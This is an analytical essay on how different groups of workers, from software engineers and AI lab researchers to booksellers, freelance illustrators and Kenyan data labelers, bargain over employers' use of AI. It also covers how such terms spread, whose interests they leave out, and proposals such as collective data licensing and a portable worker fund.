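Software engineers have traditionally relied on scarcity for bargaining power. The typical US software developer earns more than $130,000 a year, and developers who dislike an employer's policies have usually been able to find another job. Tim Newman of the advocacy group TechEquity told Axios that high pay and perks gave tech workers an "illusion of protection", which layoffs are now destroying.

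An engineer whose skills are scarce has much more power over her own pay than over workplace rules on AI. Suppose replacing her would cost the company $150,000, including recruitment and delays. She can ask for a raise of up to that amount and expect the company to consider it. But a rule that no engineer may lose a job to AI might cost the company $30 million. To match that cost, at least 200 engineers would have to be ready to leave, and each would prefer the others to take the risk. If AI helped the remaining staff cover for those who left, reducing the cost of each departure to $50,000, at least 600 would have to be ready to leave.

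A union can organize those 200 people, but unions have rarely had the chance. The technology staff at *The New York Times* won only a committee to discuss AI. They went on strike the day before the 2024 presidential election, but the paper kept its website running. Engineers build systems to run without constant attention, which makes their strikes less effective.

### AI researchers

Researchers at the leading AI companies have more individual leverage than almost any other employees. Rivals compete to hire them, California does not enforce contracts that would stop them from moving, and a company delayed by a few months could lose its lead.

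Google's staff used some of this leverage in 2018, when the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to stop, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protest concerned what Google sold, not how it used AI on its own staff, but it shows that employees can win concessions without a union and that those concessions may not last. The Pentagon found other contractors, and in February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons. The employees had no union contract, so they could not file a grievance. Later that year, some staff at Google DeepMind in London tried to join a union, partly because of the company's military work.

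The contract was also small for Google, reportedly worth about $9 million at first. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff won a much bigger concession, the reinstatement of Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board brought him back. The board gave in within five days. Nearly all the staff were ready to leave at once and had jobs to go to, so the threat was about as strong as a strike threat can be. But Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, and many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt.

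A campaign to restrain AI would set employees against those investors and possibly hurt their own finances. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but employees cannot enforce either response.

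Resigning is a poor way to win such a limit. A researcher who moves to a rival lab makes the rival stronger, and one who leaves the industry gives up influence over it. Researchers who own shares in their employer would also lose money if a pause reduced its value. US law protects employees who act together over their own pay and conditions, even without a union, but it may not protect a walkout over whether a product is safe to release. AI researchers also may not stay scarce, because the labs are trying to automate their work.

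### The bookstore with a stronger clause than Hyundai

On July 13, 2026, the staff of Solid State Books in Washington, DC, approved a three-year contract covering seven people, according to UFCW Local 400 (2026). The contract allows AI to enhance their work but not to replace human labor, and the shop may not dismiss or demote anyone, or cut their regular hours, because of AI. UFCW's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026) says the union's national bargaining staff supplied the wording.

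On the six-step scale, these seven booksellers did better than Hyundai's 40,000 car workers, who got only consultation. The booksellers' clause is also better drafted than those of many larger unions, because it prevents an employer from cutting someone's hours to almost nothing instead of laying them off.

But the shop gave up very little, because its staff recommend books, stock shelves and serve customers, and AI can do little of that. Suppose AI could save the shop $3,000 a year by writing newsletters and ordering stock. The clause would then cost it at most $9,000 over three years. If a strike cost the shop $600 a day, it would need to last 15 days to make the clause worth signing. The owner may have agreed without any threat, since an independent bookstore's customers probably like the idea of human booksellers.

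Hyundai's union wanted a veto over robots while the group was planning its factories around them. Even a very damaging strike might have cost Hyundai less than that veto. The two unions' demands were similar on paper, but meeting them would have cost the employers very different amounts.

Strong wording is therefore a poor measure of bargaining power. How much the employer had to give up is a better measure, but outsiders can seldom find that out. The number of contracts with AI clauses is also a poor measure, especially when a national union can send the same paragraph to every local branch. The booksellers' clause may still prove useful if AI gets much better at running a shop before 2029, but the owner would then have good reason to resist renewing it.

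### What separates the groups

Coverage best separates the groups with limits from those without. The clearest comparison is between ZeniMax's testers and AI researchers. The researchers are much harder to replace and could do their employers far more damage by stopping work, but only the testers have a contract. Software engineers also have scarce skills and few limits. Among the groups with low coverage, only call-center staff have a limit above the second step, and they got it from a legislature.

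This is partly true by definition, because a limit in a union contract requires a union. But scarce workers could have used their individual leverage to demand binding promises about AI, and there is little sign that they have. They seem to use that leverage to raise their pay or change jobs.

Workers tend to win stronger limits when the employer gives up less by accepting them. Port employers had already offered to keep the ban on full automation, and casinos can recover severance pay within months, whereas Hyundai would have lost control over its robots. Coverage does not explain the differences, because dockworkers, actors, screenwriters, casino staff and Hyundai's car workers all have high coverage, yet their best limits range from the second step to the sixth. The damage a strike could do does not explain them either, since Hyundai's workers could do as much as most of the others.

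That explanation is hard to test, however, because nobody outside these companies knows what each limit cost them. A fair test would estimate the cost before negotiations began, rather than infer that a limit was cheap because the employer accepted it.

Ten groups are also too few to separate the effects of four factors. With three possible ratings for each factor, there are 81 combinations, and ten groups can fill at most ten of them. Several factors tend to go together. Work stoppages by dockworkers and actors are very costly, and both groups have nearly complete coverage, so their success does not show which factor mattered more.

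The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS, won after a strike threat, bans cameras that record drivers in their cabs, according to the Center for American Progress. UPS also cannot discipline a driver based solely on tracking data, except for dishonesty, and needs the union's agreement for major changes in technology. UPS drivers have high union coverage and could also stop millions of deliveries a day, so their success does not help decide between the two explanations.

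These ten groups, like the earlier strikes over new technology, are not a random sample. A more convincing comparison would follow workers who do the same job for similar employers, some unionized and some not, as those employers adopt AI. Call centers would be a good place to start because there are many of them, they do similar work, and many are adopting AI now.

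## Whose interests the rules leave out

Employers without a union sometimes copy the terms that unions win elsewhere, and legislators copy them too. A comparison of union and non-union call centers could therefore understate what unions achieve. A limit on AI can protect people who had no part in negotiating it, but many others with a stake in AI at work get little from it.

### How terms spread

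In pattern bargaining, a union settles with one employer and then presses the others to match the deal. The United Auto Workers did this in 2023. Ford settled first, and Stellantis and General Motors accepted similar terms within five days.

AI terms seem to have spread in a similar way in entertainment. The video game performers' clause on AI use during strikes may have helped film actors win theirs. National unions also pass wording to their local branches, as the Washington booksellers' union did. These are only examples. Employers can also take the same approach with several unions, as the Hollywood studios did with all three guilds over AI training licenses.

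Non-union employers have a different reason to copy union gains. Soon after the 2023 car strikes, Toyota, Honda and Hyundai announced raises at their non-union US plants. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld found in 2011 that non-union pay was more equal in regions and industries with more union members. Both examples concern pay, and there is little evidence that employers copy limits on AI.

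Non-union employers probably copy the union limits on AI that are cheap to adopt. Suppose a publisher thinks a union would cost it $2 million a year and sees a 10 percent chance that its staff will form one. If promising notice of new AI tools cut that chance to 5 percent, the promise would be worth up to $100,000 a year to the publisher. It would not adopt a ban that cost more than that. It would also put the promise in a policy, which it could later withdraw. Terms may not spread even within one company. McClatchy's union and non-union papers, for example, have different byline practices.

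The best evidence that lawmakers borrow from contracts comes from California. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 contract required studios to give actors a "reasonably specific description" of how they would use a digital replica. The state's 2024 law on replicas uses the same phrase and also protects performers without a union. The Teamsters limited the use of tracking data at UPS and later sponsored a California law on dismissals by software, though the parallel there is looser.

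Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told Axios that union-negotiated rules could easily become federal policy, but Congress has not tried this. State legislatures have been more active, with more than 350 bills on AI and work across over 40 of them in 2025, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026). That count doesn't show how many bills borrowed from union contracts, and a union may ask employers and legislators for the same rules.

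### Freelance illustrators and translators

Suppose a publisher's standard contract lets it train AI on the book covers it buys. An illustrator who objects alone will probably lose the job to someone who doesn't. If 50 illustrators refused together, the publisher might drop the clause, but the illustrators would risk an antitrust lawsuit. US law generally treats freelancers as separate businesses, so agreeing on minimum terms can count as price-fixing, according to the Authors Guild's *FAQs on the Rights of Creators to Act Collectively*. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect them, because it excludes independent contractors.

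Screenwriters can bargain together because the studios hire them as employees. In return, the studios own what they write. Most illustrators and authors would not want that trade, since they make a living by licensing the same work several times and few publishers would pay enough to own it outright.

The law on whether contractors can bargain collectively is not fully settled. Two statutes, from 1914 and 1932, exempt labor disputes from antitrust law, and the second applies even when the two sides are not employer and employee. In 2022 a federal appeals court relied on both to protect freelance jockeys in Puerto Rico who had struck over pay. The FTC took the jockeys' side for contractors generally in its January 2025 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers*, under which contractors may be exempt when they bargain over pay for their labor or working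 conditions.

That statement gives freelancers little security. It does not bind private plaintiffs, and two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chair soon afterward. A year later the FTC had not formally withdrawn it, but the law firm WSGR advised caution in relying on it. The Federalist Society commentary *Parting Shots* argues that the agency's theory contradicts about a century of case law.

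AI makes the legal problem harder. The jockeys were selling their labor, whereas an illustrator often licenses a finished picture, and the Authors Guild worries that courts will not count licensing as labor. Illustrators who agreed on a day rate might then face less legal risk than those who agreed never to license their work for AI training.

Competition law also protects freelancers from their clients. In March 2025 the UK's competition regulator fined companies a total of £4.2 million for colluding over the pay of freelancers who worked on sports broadcasts. Freelancers therefore have reason to want an exemption for themselves but not for the companies that hire them.

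The European Union went further in 2022 with guidelines that allow self-employed people without staff to bargain collectively if their situation resembles that of employees or if they face a much stronger client. In Croatia, translators who subtitle programs for the public broadcaster formed a union branch and raised their rates. The European Federation of Journalists says they could become the country's first freelance translators with a collective agreement. The translators now have a way to ask for limits on the broadcaster's use of AI, although the higher rates don't impose any.

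### Data labelers in Kenya

Data labelers tag images, moderate posts and check chatbots' answers so that AI companies can train and correct their systems. In Kenya, many work for outsourcing companies. If the workers ask for more money, the outsourcing company can blame its client's budget, and the client can point out that it doesn't employ them. The client can also end the contract. More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Meta did this to the Nairobi contractor Sama, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026).

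*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) profiles Michael Geoffrey Asia, a former labeler who spent eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame. He then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot, using personas assigned by software. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Those agreements also weaken bargaining, because people who can't talk about their work will find it hard to compare terms.

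The association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had 1,100 by June 2026. It and WageIndicator surveyed labelers during the Meta layoffs. Men had earned about $200 and women about $170 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. But only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover both living costs and the costs of self-employment, such as internet access. Only 57 people answered, and they chose to take part, so the figures are rough.

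Organizers in Kenya have won a few improvements. The outsourcing company CloudFactory now offers contracts of three or six months on new projects, a sign of how insecure the work was before. The Data Labelers Association is also working with government ministries to draft a code of conduct for employers, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Fairwork, an Oxford project that rates working conditions, recorded 22 changes or new commitments at Sama between 2023 and 2025 but gave the company only 3 points out of 10.

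In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements where they work, as Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. Kenya's union federation said it would use the ruling in court against employers who discriminate, according to Eastleigh Voice's *COTU backs High Court decision allowing outsourced workers to unionise*. The ruling should help agency staff who work beside a company's permanent employees. Data labelers will probably gain less, because their client is usually a foreign company with no collective agreement in Kenya.

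A more promising route is a 2017 French law that makes large companies responsible for preventing abuses in their operations abroad. The French union CGT, the Data Labelers Association and a Kenyan rights group, The Oversight Lab, are using it against the outsourcing company Teleperformance. In September 2026 they served the company formal notice over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported. The complaints include unpaid social security contributions and punishment of union members, according to *Workers' internationalism in action* (Martial, 2026), a sympathetic account in a socialist magazine. Teleperformance has three months, until December, to respond, after which the CGT can go to court.

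This route works only when the parent company is in a country with such a law. Sama is based in San Francisco, and the United States has no equivalent. The Standard (2026) reported that Kenyan data workers and other platform workers have also called for an international convention on platform work. However, a convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

None of these results limits how an employer uses AI. The labelers are still trying to get pay and contracts that unionized workers in rich countries take for granted.

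### People who have not been hired yet

Unions answer to the people who elect their leaders and vote on their contracts. Someone who hopes to join the occupation in three years can do neither, even if the contract leads employers to hire fewer people.

US law reinforces this. In 1989 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Minneapolis newspaper did not have to bargain with its union over drug tests for job applicants, because applicants are not employees. A union can still bargain over staffing levels, which affect how many people an employer hires, but it has weaker rights to negotiate on behalf of applicants.

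Some unions have their own reasons to care about newcomers. US construction unions run apprenticeship programs with employers, and the apprentices become members who pay dues and contribute to pension funds. The Writers Guild has a similar interest because its health fund needs more people working. A union that represents only one shrinking department has much less to gain from new recruits.

### Patients, readers and other customers

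Customers are easy to leave out because each of them has little at stake. Suppose a rule that reserves translation for people preserves $20,000 a year for each of 100 translators and costs a million customers $3 each. The customers lose $3 million in total, which is more than the $2 million the translators gain. But the translators are likely to attend meetings about the rule, while a customer is unlikely to take a day off work to save $3. The economist Mancur Olson made this point about small and large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

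An employer that wants to cut costs partly represents customers' interests, because it also opposes the rule. But it will pass the savings on only if competition forces it to, and it may be willing to make the service worse if customers can't easily tell.

Workers are often better placed than the people they serve to notice when a service gets worse. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by their union, over 60 percent did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI, according to the Roosevelt Institute. The union wants hospitals to keep unproven AI out of clinical care. The survey measures nurses' opinions, not harm to patients, and the union has jobs to protect. Still, both nurses and patients are worse off if a bad tool overrides a nurse's judgment.

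### What the clauses cover

AI terms in existing contracts mostly follow the interests of the people who negotiated them.

| Subject | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Studios need an actor's permission for most uses of a digital replica | Actors whom a studio wants to copy |
| Credit | AI-generated text does not reduce a screenwriter's credit | Screenwriters who get work |
| Pay | Las Vegas casinos owe $2,000 per year of service to staff they lay off because of technology | Long-serving staff most of all |
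| Current jobs | Ziff Davis may not lay off staff as a result of generative AI | Current staff |
| Future jobs | *The New Republic* may not use AI to fill vacancies | Whoever gets the job |
| Quality | Politico must have human oversight of AI in newsgathering | Readers as well as journalists |
| Hiring of beginners | None | |
| Prices or access for customers | None | |

The Writers Guild's minimum staffing rule and Hyundai's hiring promise are partial exceptions because they cover future jobs, so they will also help people who weren't there when the unions negotiated. But a studio can meet the staffing rule by hiring only veterans. None of these terms reserves a place for a beginner or requires an employer to keep the simpler tasks that beginners learn from.

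The table covers only AI terms, mainly from contracts that attracted attention, so it may miss help for beginners elsewhere in the same agreements. The lack of price clauses is also weak evidence that unions don't care about customers, because US employers generally don't have to bargain over what they charge. A union that fixed prices with a group of employers could break antitrust law, and customers would have little reason to welcome the deal.

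### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes letting freelancers and other people who produce information bargain with AI companies as a group. The paper starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero even when the information was expensive to produce.

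Suppose an AI company would pay $10 million to train an image generator on the work of 10,000 illustrators. Leaving out any one of them would barely affect the generator, so the company has no reason to pay her anything. If all 10,000 license their work only as a group, they could get up to $10 million, or $1,000 each.

Vincent and colleagues want trusted organizations to negotiate for such groups over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Under their proposal, governments would exempt these negotiations from antitrust law, researchers would develop better ways to estimate what data is worth, and producers would try to block AI companies from taking data without a deal. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies would gain too, because people who get nothing for their work will publish less of it. They support their case with argument and do not estimate how large these effects would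 be.

A narrower version is before Congress. The Protect Working Musicians Act would let independent musicians negotiate jointly with streaming platforms and AI developers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Congresswoman Ross Introduces Legislation to Support Independent Musicians* (2026). Musicians would qualify if they had earned under $1 million from licensing in the previous year or ran a small business, according to PolicySoup's *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026). Ross introduced one version in May and another in June. The second went to the House Judiciary Committee, according to U.S. Congress' *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026* (2026). The bill faces the same January deadline as the AI bills that unions support. The Authors Guild has drafted similar exemptions for writers and artists.

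Critics of such exemptions expect them to harm customers. Truth on the Market's *Last-Minute Biden Labor-Antitrust Initiatives May 'Have No Future'* argues that even the FTC's milder policy could undermine competition and reduce consumer welfare. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel". For example, a group that controlled most medical illustrations might charge so much that only the largest AI companies could afford them, which would concentrate power further.

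The proposal may also come too late for many freelancers. The company in the example would offer far less if it had already copied the pictures or could use others. Even $1,000 is poor compensation for an illustrator who loses half her commissions. Joint licensing pays people for helping to build AI but does not stop their clients from using AI.

### A support fund that moves with the worker

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning British think tank, wants to help people who have little power at any one workplace. In a survey IPPR (2026) published, half the workers had no say in decisions about AI at work. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes a levy that would pay into a shared fund, with workers enrolled automatically. Each worker would have a digital wallet to pay for training, legal help or membership of a union or another approved organization, and would keep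 it when changing jobs.

A freelancer or temporary worker could use such a fund without persuading colleagues to form a union. Approved organizations might do work like that of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, whose members often work alone in private homes. The Roosevelt Institute reports that the alliance built Ask Aya, an AI tool that explains to workers what their rights are and helps them prepare for negotiations.

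The fund would have to be large to change much. If the levy were 0.5 percent of pay, someone earning £30,000 would have £150 a year, less than a year's dues at some large unions. Employers paying the levy would probably recover part of the cost through smaller raises. If the government had to approve the organizations, ministers could also cut off funding to those they disliked.

Individual wallets also create a free-rider problem. If a union wins a limit on AI, everyone at the workplace benefits, including people who spent their £150 on a training course. Many would sensibly choose the course, leaving the union with less money to win limits. Besides the fund, IPPR wants employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. The fund would do nothing for labelers in Nairobi or for people who have yet to find a first job.

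### The case against more vetoes

Giving more groups a say could make AI rules fairer to workers but worse for everyone else. Suppose a hospital wants AI to translate discharge instructions for patients who arrive at night, when no interpreter is on duty. If the nurses, the interpreters, the IT staff and the translators whose work trained the system each had a veto and an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four would. If any group refused, patients would go home with instructions they couldn't read, and none of the four groups would suffer for it.

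As with licensing rules, the strength of this objection depends on how well the AI works and whose interests it serves. The objection also applies to few of the limits workers have won, because requirements for notice, severance pay and human review of dismissals rarely keep a useful service from the public.

As more groups get a say, it matters more that they can bargain over terms but not refuse AI outright. The hospital could give the interpreters a job guarantee, have them check a sample of the translations, and still start using the system next month. IPPR's fund would be even less of an obstacle, since it would help displaced workers without requiring anyone's permission to introduce AI. But employers would still decide how to use AI, which many of these workers wanted to influence.
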